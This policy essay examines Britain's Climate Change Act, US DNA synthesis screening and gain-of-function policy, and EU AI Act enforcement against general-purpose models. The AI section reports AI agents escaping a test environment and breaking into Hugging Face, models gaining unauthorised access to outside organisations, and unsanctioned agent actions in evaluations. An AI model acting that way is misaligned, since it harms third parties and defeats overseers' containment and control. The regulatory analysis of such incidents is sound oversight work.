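The British House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. The Act originally required Britain to cut greenhouse-gas emissions to 80% below 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to net zero, which means the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits.

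Since few ministers will be in office in 2050, the Act divides the task into five-year carbon budgets, each of which caps the country's total emissions for the period. The government has to set each budget about twelve years before it begins, so that investors know what to expect. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts with its own staff, recommends the level of each budget. Ministers can reject its advice but must explain why to Parliament. They must also prepare policies to meet the budgets and report on those policies to Parliament. The committee publishes an assessment of progress every year, and the government has to respond.

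In June 2026 the British government proposed the seventh budget, which covers 2038 to 2042 and would require emissions to be 87% below the 1990 level. Beament notes in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* that the proposal followed the committee's advice and met the Act's end-of-June deadline.

The Act sets no fine for exceeding a budget, but the government must then publish proposals to make up the excess in later years. The ministers responsible may have left office well before the final figures are known. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on embarrassment and on lawsuits about whether the government has planned properly.

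### The rulings against inadequate plans

Campaign groups have won two such lawsuits. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the emissions cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. The minister approved the strategy without knowing how much each policy was expected to contribute, so he could not properly judge whether the unquantified policies would make up the gap. The report to Parliament also left out these figures.

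The government published a more detailed plan in March 2023, and in May 2024 the High Court found that plan unlawful as well. The minister had assumed that nearly all the policies would succeed in full, although officials had doubts about many of them and had not given him enough information to judge the risks. A Labour government published a third plan in October 2025.

The judges required ministers to have a credible basis for claiming that they would meet the law's targets, and to show it to Parliament, but did not order anyone to cut emissions or choose a particular policy. A government could satisfy this modest requirement with a careful plan that it later failed to carry out. But the requirement made the gap between promises and policies public more than ten years before the end of the budget period, when there was still time to close it.

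### How much of Britain's decline the Act explains

British emissions were about 54% below their 1990 level by 2024, while American emissions in 2022 were about 3% below their 1990 level, although the American population had grown faster. The British figure leaves out international flights and the emissions from making imported goods, so the emissions that British consumers cause have fallen by less than 54%.

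Much of the British decline had nothing to do with the Act. Electricity companies began replacing coal with North Sea gas in the 1990s, and heavy industry shrank. Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who defends the Act, puts the fall since 2008 at almost 42% in the opinion article *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*. If that figure is right, emissions had already fallen by about a fifth in the eighteen years before the Act. The yearly decline was faster after the Act, partly because of the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

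Britain stayed within its first three carbon budgets, by 1%, 14% and 15%. These margins are weak evidence of the Act's effect, because the recession made the early budgets easier to meet. Most of the later cuts came from closing coal power stations, the last of which shut in September 2024. A separate tax law set a minimum carbon price for power stations from 2013. Marion Leroutier estimated in 2022 that this price had cut the sector's emissions by an average of 20 to 26% a year between 2013 and 2017, compared with what they would have been without it. European pollution rules and subsidies for wind power also helped to reduce emissions.

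The Act may have made such policies more likely. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan interviewed officials, politicians and other insiders about its first decade. Most believed that the Act had improved climate policy, most clearly in electricity, and kept it on the agenda through changes of government, but these are the opinions of people close to the work. In a broader 2020 study, Shaikh Eskander and Fankhauser compared 133 countries and found that each new climate law reduced carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 0.78% a year over its first three years, and by 1.79% after that. Countries that pass climate laws may differ from others in ways the study could not measure, and an average over many kinds of law is weak evidence about this one. The Act probably contributed to the decline in Britain's emissions, but nobody has shown how much.

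### Party support and what repeal would take

The Climate Change Act no longer has the near-unanimous support it had in 2008. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won a majority at the next election, as Ward (2025) notes in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Reform UK, a right-wing party that has grown quickly, also wants to abandon net zero. The House of Commons still approved the seventh carbon budget comfortably in June 2026. Holder (2026), in *'A decisive moment'*, reports that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens voted for it, while the Conservatives and Reform opposed it.

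Critics argue that the Act raises energy bills. The government replies that clean power protects households from fossil-fuel price shocks such as those that followed the invasion of Ukraine and the war in Iran. Critics also argue that Britain can do little about the climate alone because it produces less than 1% of global emissions, which is EPA's futility argument applied to a whole country.

The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie planned to ask the Commons on 2 September 2026 for permission to introduce a repeal bill. Heylings writes that the motion was dropped the night before, possibly because he had just joined the party's leadership team and backbenchers normally bring such motions. The bill would have had almost no chance of becoming law with Labour in power.

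A government could repeal the Climate Change Act with an ordinary Act of Parliament, because the British constitution gives no Act special protection and a simple majority in the Commons can repeal any earlier one. The House of Lords could delay the bill for about a year, but by convention it does not block what a winning party promised in its manifesto. Ministers used the Climate Change Act's powers to create Britain's carbon market, so they would have to end the market or give it a new legal basis. Long-term contracts with wind and solar farms rest on other legislation and would continue.

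Scotland has already shown that a government about to miss a legal target can remove it. Scottish law required a 75% cut in emissions by 2030. In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee said that Scotland could no longer achieve this. The Scottish Parliament abolished the target that November.

### Whether climate law should bind later governments

The prospect of repeal weakens a rule even while it is in force. For example, a company might be considering equipment that will pay for itself only if a carbon limit lasts for twelve years, a period that includes three elections. If each election brings a 10% chance of repeal, the limit has a 73% chance of surviving (0.9^3). If each brings a 30% chance, the limit's chance of surviving drops to 34%, and the company may sensibly wait. These numbers are invented, but American power companies have had good reason to think this way since 2015.

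Richard Lazarus, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change* (2009) that climate laws should restrain later legislatures. People pay the costs of cutting emissions now, while most of the benefits go to people in the future or in other countries. Even if a legislature passes a climate law, its successors will face constant pressure from voters and industries to undo it. Lazarus recommended features that would make a climate law hard to weaken for short-term reasons but easy to adjust as knowledge improves. Britain's Act, with its independent advisers and budgets set years in advance, is close to this idea, except that nothing in it can stop Parliament from repealing it.

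The democratic objection to entrenchment is that voters in 2008 had no better right to decide energy policy for 2040 than voters in 2040 will have. Choices about who pays for new boilers and power lines are ordinary political decisions, and people who dislike the result should be able to vote for something else. Entrenchment can also preserve mistakes. Congress has in effect entrenched the Clean Air Act by failing to agree on amendments, which protected EPA's authority during the first Trump administration. The same deadlock would make a Supreme Court ruling against that authority very hard to reverse.

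Supporters of restraint can reply that inaction also constrains later governments. A later parliament can repeal a carbon budget in a few months, but it cannot quickly remove the carbon dioxide that an earlier one allowed. This justifies some protection for climate law, though it does not establish how much, and it supports limits on total emissions more than any particular way of meeting them. Britain forces governments to admit what they are doing but leaves them free to change the law, which avoids most of the democratic objection but means that one election could end the arrangement.

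Germany has gone further by using its constitution. Its 2019 climate law required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 but said little about what would follow. In March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled the law partly unconstitutional. The judges accepted the 2030 target but objected that it would use up so much of the country's remaining carbon allowance that later governments might have to restrict people's freedom drastically. They ordered parliament to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. Within months parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

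A simple majority in the German parliament cannot overturn that ruling, because changing the constitution takes two-thirds of both chambers. But the ruling protects the overall path for cutting emissions more than the measures needed to follow it. In 2024 parliament loosened the rules that had required each ministry to act when its own sector, such as transport, missed its yearly target.

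## Rules for gene synthesis and dangerous pathogen research

The United States has never had a general law requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check what they are selling and to whom, whereas EPA had a statute, though an old one, to work from when it set out to limit greenhouse gases. Without such a law, successive presidents have relied on advice to the industry and conditions on research grants. The strictest policy so far, issued on 5 November 2026, covers only buyers who take federal money.

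A deliberate release or a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. A single person or laboratory could cause one, as in Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, so much of the risk may remain even if nearly everyone obeys the rules.

### What the rules cover

Gene synthesis companies make physical DNA or RNA from a sequence that a customer sends as a text file. Biologists use these products in ordinary work on vaccines, crops and medicines. To screen an order, a company checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the product, and compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It then fills, delays or refuses the order. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), a draft from the US health department, gave the purpose of screening as reducing the risk that people "with ill intent" would exploit the trade. A government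 with its own weapons laboratories, as the Soviet Union had, would not need a commercial supplier.

Other rules govern experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. People often call this gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless work. Supporters say the risky experiments help scientists recognise dangerous strains early and prepare for them. But Reason (2025) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as saying that such work does not protect anyone from pandemics and could start one by accident.

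### The select agent rules

One part of the American system, the control of dangerous organisms, does rest on statute. In 1995 an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by post, and prosecutors could charge him only with fraud. In response, Congress regulated transfers of dangerous organisms the next year, and it extended the controls to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

The select agent rules cover several dozen listed organisms and toxins. Anyone who holds one must register, submit staff to an FBI background check and admit inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. These duties apply whoever pays for the research. Civil fines were originally capped at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, and unregistered possession can bring five years in prison.

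However, the rules depend on a list and mainly regulate who may hold the organisms. They do not require DNA companies to screen their orders.

### From advice to grant conditions

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how screening developed without legislation. The government published voluntary guidance for DNA companies in 2010, and companies wrote it into their own standards, which they updated in 2017. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) revised the government's guidance and addressed buyers as well as sellers, but it remained voluntary.

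The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published in April 2024, grantees could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by ARI, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, argued that this had allowed "dangerous gaps" and called for outside audits and realistic tests. *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), written for a consortium of biology researchers, also said grantees should buy only from suppliers that had passed an independent assessment.

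A separate 2024 policy on risky experiments also applied through federal funding. It required funded institutions to review work that someone could misuse or that might produce a pathogen with greater pandemic potential.

### The order of May 2025 and its late replacements

President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the screening framework in January 2025. The framework's purchasing rule was still due to start on 26 April, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework and 120 days to do the same for the research policy.

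Both deadlines passed without a new policy. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) said in a letter to the science office that it was still unclear whether a new screening framework existed. The research policy came out on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late, and the screening policy on 5 November, fifteen months late.

In the meantime, it was unclear which screening rules applied. The health department kept the 2024 framework on its website with a note that agencies would revise or replace it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that revoking the Biden order had not obviously cancelled the conditions that funding agencies had already adopted, but *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* treats those conditions as cancelled by the 2025 order. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No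 Clear Playbook*, warned that a stricter federal screening standard would take effect on 13 October 2026 without the guidance that officials had promised. Three weeks later the government replaced the framework. A company that had invested in meeting the old standard could fairly complain that nobody had told it whether to continue.

The gap was smaller for risky experiments. The order required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function work immediately, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists instructions to researchers from 7 May and 18 June 2025. NIH later withdrew the May instructions, according to a University of Maine notice. Reason reported in September 2025 that NIH still appeared to be funding some risky virology.

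The July 2026 policy ends federal support for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, and restricts some research abroad. Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research* explains that the government moved from using a list of pathogens towards judging the risk of each project. Researchers and their institutions have to do much of the judging, and doubtful cases get further review.

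### What the November policy requires

From October 2027, when the screening policy is fully in force, recipients of federal life-science money may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must block any job that an approved screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

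NIST also has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with trial orders. This should be a large improvement on taking a company's word. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Without enough testers, the certificates could become another form of self-attestation.

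Grantees face heavy penalties. A researcher who violates the policy can lose current funding and eligibility for funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A university that claims grant money while knowingly breaking the purchasing rule could have to pay several times what the government lost.

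These rules do not apply to a company that pays for its own research. Grant terms bind only recipients, who agree to them by taking the money, and the president cannot create a general duty for private citizens without a statute. To address this gap, the 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research, including proposed legislation where existing powers fell short.

The grant condition may still affect private buyers, because a supplier that serves both universities and private firms may find it simpler to screen every order. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to encourage screening abroad too. That is plausible for suppliers that want federally funded customers, but others have little reason to take on the cost. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about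 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and many of them may have no federally funded customers.

### Routes to binding law

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. PolicyRisk's bill tracker describes audits, random tests and, for suppliers that fail to comply, loss of certification. Civil penalties could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. For a large supplier, losing its certificate could cost far more than the fine.

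NTI, which campaigns for mandatory screening, wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and apply the merged bill to every supplier. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. The bills have support from both parties and from the large American synthesis companies. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials also asked for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Hopkins nevertheless counts congressional gridlock among the main obstacles.

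The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* says it would impose screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesis equipment. As an EU regulation, it would bind companies directly, regardless of who their customers were, but the European Parliament and national governments must first approve it. The proposal, as published by the Council of the EU, says that differing or missing national rules raise costs and put careful companies at a disadvantage. If national inspectorates enforce the Act, as they do most EU product rules, some of those differences could return.

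Britain has relied on guidance for screening synthetic DNA. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses everyone who buys or sells it in the country, and a minister confirmed in February 2026 that the guidance was voluntary (Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026)). By August, ministers were considering changing the law to require screening, according to people familiar with the plans (The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026)).

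| Measure | Suppliers covered | Who checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, November 2026 | Those selling to federal grantees | NIST | Loss of funding for the buyer, for up to five years |
| S. 3741 (not passed) | Makers and sellers of synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines | Commerce Department, with audits and tests | Loss of certification; fines up to $750,000 |
| EU Biotech Act (proposed) | Suppliers of certain high-risk products and benchtop machines | Probably national authorities | Probably set by each country |
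| British guidance, 2024 | All suppliers in the UK, voluntarily | No inspector | None |

### The industry's own consortium

Companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, before the American government finished its first guidance. Members agree to screen sequences and customers under a common protocol. The consortium showed that a commercial supplier could screen and stay in business, and it gave governments a working model to copy.

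Its reach is harder to measure. The consortium estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* concludes that the remaining 20% goes unscreened. That does not follow, because a company can screen without joining the consortium. The estimate is also the industry's own, is nearly ten years old, and measures capacity rather than the number of companies. A few large members could account for most of the capacity while many small suppliers stayed outside.

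Better figures may come from a DSIT and RAND Europe survey, which the British government commissioned to ask suppliers about their screening. Such surveys rely on what companies report about themselves, and companies that screen are probably more willing to answer. Trial orders are better evidence of what a supplier does.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) explains that Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds this work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% target applied only to suppliers that screen, meeting both targets exactly would leave 28% of suppliers either not screening or failing the tests (1 − 0.8 × 0.9).

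A consortium cannot close the gap because it cannot compel companies to join or stop members from leaving. Voluntary commitments by AI companies have the same weakness. Competition makes this worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that a specialist who reviews suspicious orders costs $150,000 a year. That adds $1.50 to each order for a company that fills 100,000 a year, and $30 for one that fills 5,000. A company that screens also delays some honest customers and turns away doubtful ones, who may go to a rival. A small supplier might therefore skip screening, and a large one might want a law that made its rivals pay for it too.

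The same motive is a reason to be cautious about the industry's support. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks, and large companies could press for requirements that only they can afford. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, reply that uniform standards guard against capture and that free screening software has cut the cost of complying. Software helps less with investigating customers, which takes staff time. Franz and colleagues also cite a British analysis that put the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Any such ratio depends on a guess about how often screening would prevent a disaster, so it is much less certain than the costs.

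### Whether broad rules stop useful research

Many scientists object more to the July 2026 ban on funding dangerous experiments than to the screening of DNA orders. Infectious disease and biosafety experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that restricting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. For example, a laboratory may need to learn whether a virus could become resistant to a new drug before doctors rely on the drug. If the rule is vague and a whole university can lose its funding over a mistake, administrators have good reason to stop projects that the government never meant to ban.

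Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised risky experiments, welcomes the breadth. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he argues that no list could cover everything biologists will discover, so grey areas need case-by-case review. He is right about lists, but case-by-case review works only if researchers can get a quick and consistent answer, which the government had trouble giving in 2025 and 2026.

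A narrow statute on gene synthesis would avoid much of this conflict because it would not ban any experiments. It could specify who must screen, who inspects them and the penalties for violations, while letting an agency set and update the list of dangerous sequences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports S. 3741 partly because the bill would give researchers and companies clear standards that many leading firms already follow. A statute would also last longer than a White House policy, which the next president can withdraw, and explicit wording would protect the agency from the kind of legal challenge that defeated the Clean Power Plan.

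A durable law is hard to fix if Congress gets the details wrong, as the long deadlock over the Clean Air Act shows. NTI's proposal addresses this reasonably well by having Commerce review its screening rules every two years. A similarly narrow law for risky experiments would be harder to write, because supporters and opponents of a ban disagree about which experiments are worth the danger.

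## The European Union's AI Act

Unlike the American screening policy for synthetic DNA, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding law. It applies to any company selling AI in the Union's 27 member countries, wherever the company is based. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. The part that bears on catastrophic risk is a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Companies have had to follow the rules since August 2025, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

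### Which models pose systemic risk

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act puts extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

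Companies know how much computing power they use, so the threshold is easy to apply, but increasingly capable models will fall below it as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take about a ninth of that two years later. The Commission would then have to notice a model with that capability and designate it.

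Providers of these models have four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm;
- report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft.

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

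A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and send the Commission a report on each new model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that companies outside the code have the same legal duties but can expect more questions about how they meet them.

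The code is stricter than the Act on some points. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the Act pays little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the code demands extensive precautions. But they warn that companies have wide discretion under such codes and help write the technical standards. A company that sets its own limit on acceptable risk is in a similar position to TEPCO, which calculated the size of the tsunami its own reactors had to withstand.

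### From notification to a fine

Suppose an American company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and wants to sell it in Europe. The law would apply in this order:

1. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. It tests the model, reduces the risks it finds and appoints a representative in the Union.
3. Once the model is on sale, the company monitors it and reports serious incidents. The code allows between two and fifteen days for a first report, depending on the harm.
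4. If the Commission has doubts, it can demand documents and information.
5. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
6. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict sales or withdraw the model.
7. It can fine a company that broke the rules intentionally or through negligence.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission a broad right of access. The Commission can ask a company for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and any access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the company to learn what they were testing.

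A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and it can challenge the fine in the Union's courts. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if a breach seems likely on first examination and there is a risk of serious harm.

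The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so the €15m figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500m. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be over €9bn. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the 3% limit to that too.

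The maximum fine is a large sum but equals only about eleven days' sales. If a company thought it had a one-in-five chance of receiving that fine for releasing a model without proper tests, its expected loss would be about two days' sales, while finishing the tests might delay the release by weeks. An order to withdraw the model is a stronger threat because it could stop the company's European sales of the model for as long as the order lasted.

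### The AI Office

The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, is part of a Commission department rather than an independent agency. It had about 140 employees in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the new powers began. About ten companies make the most advanced models, so the unit had fewer than four people per company.

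The Office has no protected budget of its own within the Commission. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9m for outside help with testing models for dangerous capabilities. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and funding inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Outside scientists make up for some of this. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can formally alert it to a systemic risk. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. But few people outside the companies can evaluate the most advanced models, and the Commission has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the past year. This precaution is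 sensible, but it leaves even fewer experts to choose from, because AI companies hire many of the same specialists.

The Commission also promotes the industry that the Office supervises. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the most important task was to speed up the development of Europe's own models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Japan's economy ministry similarly both promoted and supervised nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. The Commission's conflict of interest is weaker because most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, but it would grow if a European company became a leading developer.

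### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about twenty on copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the safety questions covered protection against theft, the access companies give outside evaluators, and monitoring after release.

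The AI Office's first requests for information from providers of general-purpose AI were less forceful than they sounded. The Office titled them "Simple request for information", Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies have a legal duty to answer, but according to Euractiv, the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not responding.

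In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient. On 6 November it sent the companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe.

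In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report cannot produce information that a company lacks, so the AI Office needs a way to find out for itself, which it has in its power to evaluate models.

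Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the October inquiry an investigation. In November, however, Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possible next step. The Office therefore mainly asked questions in its first months of enforcement.

A regulator may have good reason to start slowly, because it could lose in court if it restricts a model on poor evidence. But a full case may take long enough for an AI company to release several new models. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later.

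### Models that are still in testing

The July incidents also exposed a possible gap in the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption puts the escapes outside the Commission's authority. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market.

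On that reading, the Commission could punish an escape but might be unable to require better containment beforehand, and punishment after a catastrophe would come too late. The Commission could make a stronger argument from the Act's list of duties, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The exemption and the duty are hard to reconcile, and no court has yet ruled on them.

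### What the Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The main change was to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or the justice system.

| Part of the Act | Original start | After the Omnibus |
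|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels for AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| High-risk systems in listed uses | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
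| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

Supporters of the delay pointed out that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and that many governments had not appointed the authorities that were to enforce the rules. They also argued that European firms were falling behind American and Chinese ones. In July 2025, dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause.

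Virkkunen had opposed a delay that September. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that she wanted the standards and national authorities to be ready in time. Two months later, the Commission justified postponement by saying that they were not ready. Critics saw this as giving in to industry and to pressure from Washington, and civil society groups called the wider package a rollback of digital rights. A missed deadline is a poor reason to relax a rule if the people who missed it would benefit. But the practical case for postponement also had merit, because most of the companies did not control when standards bodies finished their work or when governments appointed inspectors.

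The final law sets fixed start dates. The original proposal had tied the start to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for the listed uses. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but nothing guarantees that the authorities will be ready. In July 2026 the Commission still said that enforcement would depend on member states properly designating those authorities and giving them enough resources.

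The postponement did not change the systemic-risk rules, so it had little direct effect on the part of the Act that deals with catastrophe. It still had some relevance, because the delayed rules cover AI that helps run electricity and water supplies. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's duties, which now include supervising AI within very large online platforms and AI products whose maker also built the underlying model.

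Companies that break the new ban on sexual images face fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum fine for failing to control a systemic risk.

### Evaluators without authority in other countries

Few governments have even the powers that the AI Office has. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that have influence over AI but no frontier developer. They read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills as they stood on 30 July 2026, and recorded each jurisdiction's provisions, or the lack of them, on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting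 incidents.

Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, and eleven covered all four, but only five had more than one provision on each. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty required a developer to evaluate its model. Almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on what it found.

The study is a working paper, and its count of provisions gives a minor clause the same weight as a major duty. It measures what the texts contain, not what officials do with them. The finding about evaluation bodies still matters because governments have tended to build technical expertise without giving anyone the authority to act on it. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most capable public evaluators. Schwab and colleagues note that it recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten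 evaluation runs in 2026. The institute could publish that result but has no legal power to keep a model off the market.

Separating evaluation from authority can help because companies may be more open with evaluators who cannot punish them. American air-accident investigators have long made recommendations that a separate agency decides whether to impose. This arrangement works only if some agency has the power to act on the findings, and most of the twenty jurisdictions have no such agency for the developers of general-purpose models. The AI Office, by contrast, has strong powers but few evaluators.

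### AI agents and divided responsibility

Gardhouse and colleagues examined whether the Act suits AI agents. They checked its provisions and the code's against five problems: unreliable performance, misuse, privacy, fairness and human oversight. They also considered three weaknesses in how institutions apply the law: its reliance on industry self-regulation, the division of enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, and a shortage of expertise and money. Their analysis is legal, so it shows where the rules fit badly but not how often agents cause harm as a result.

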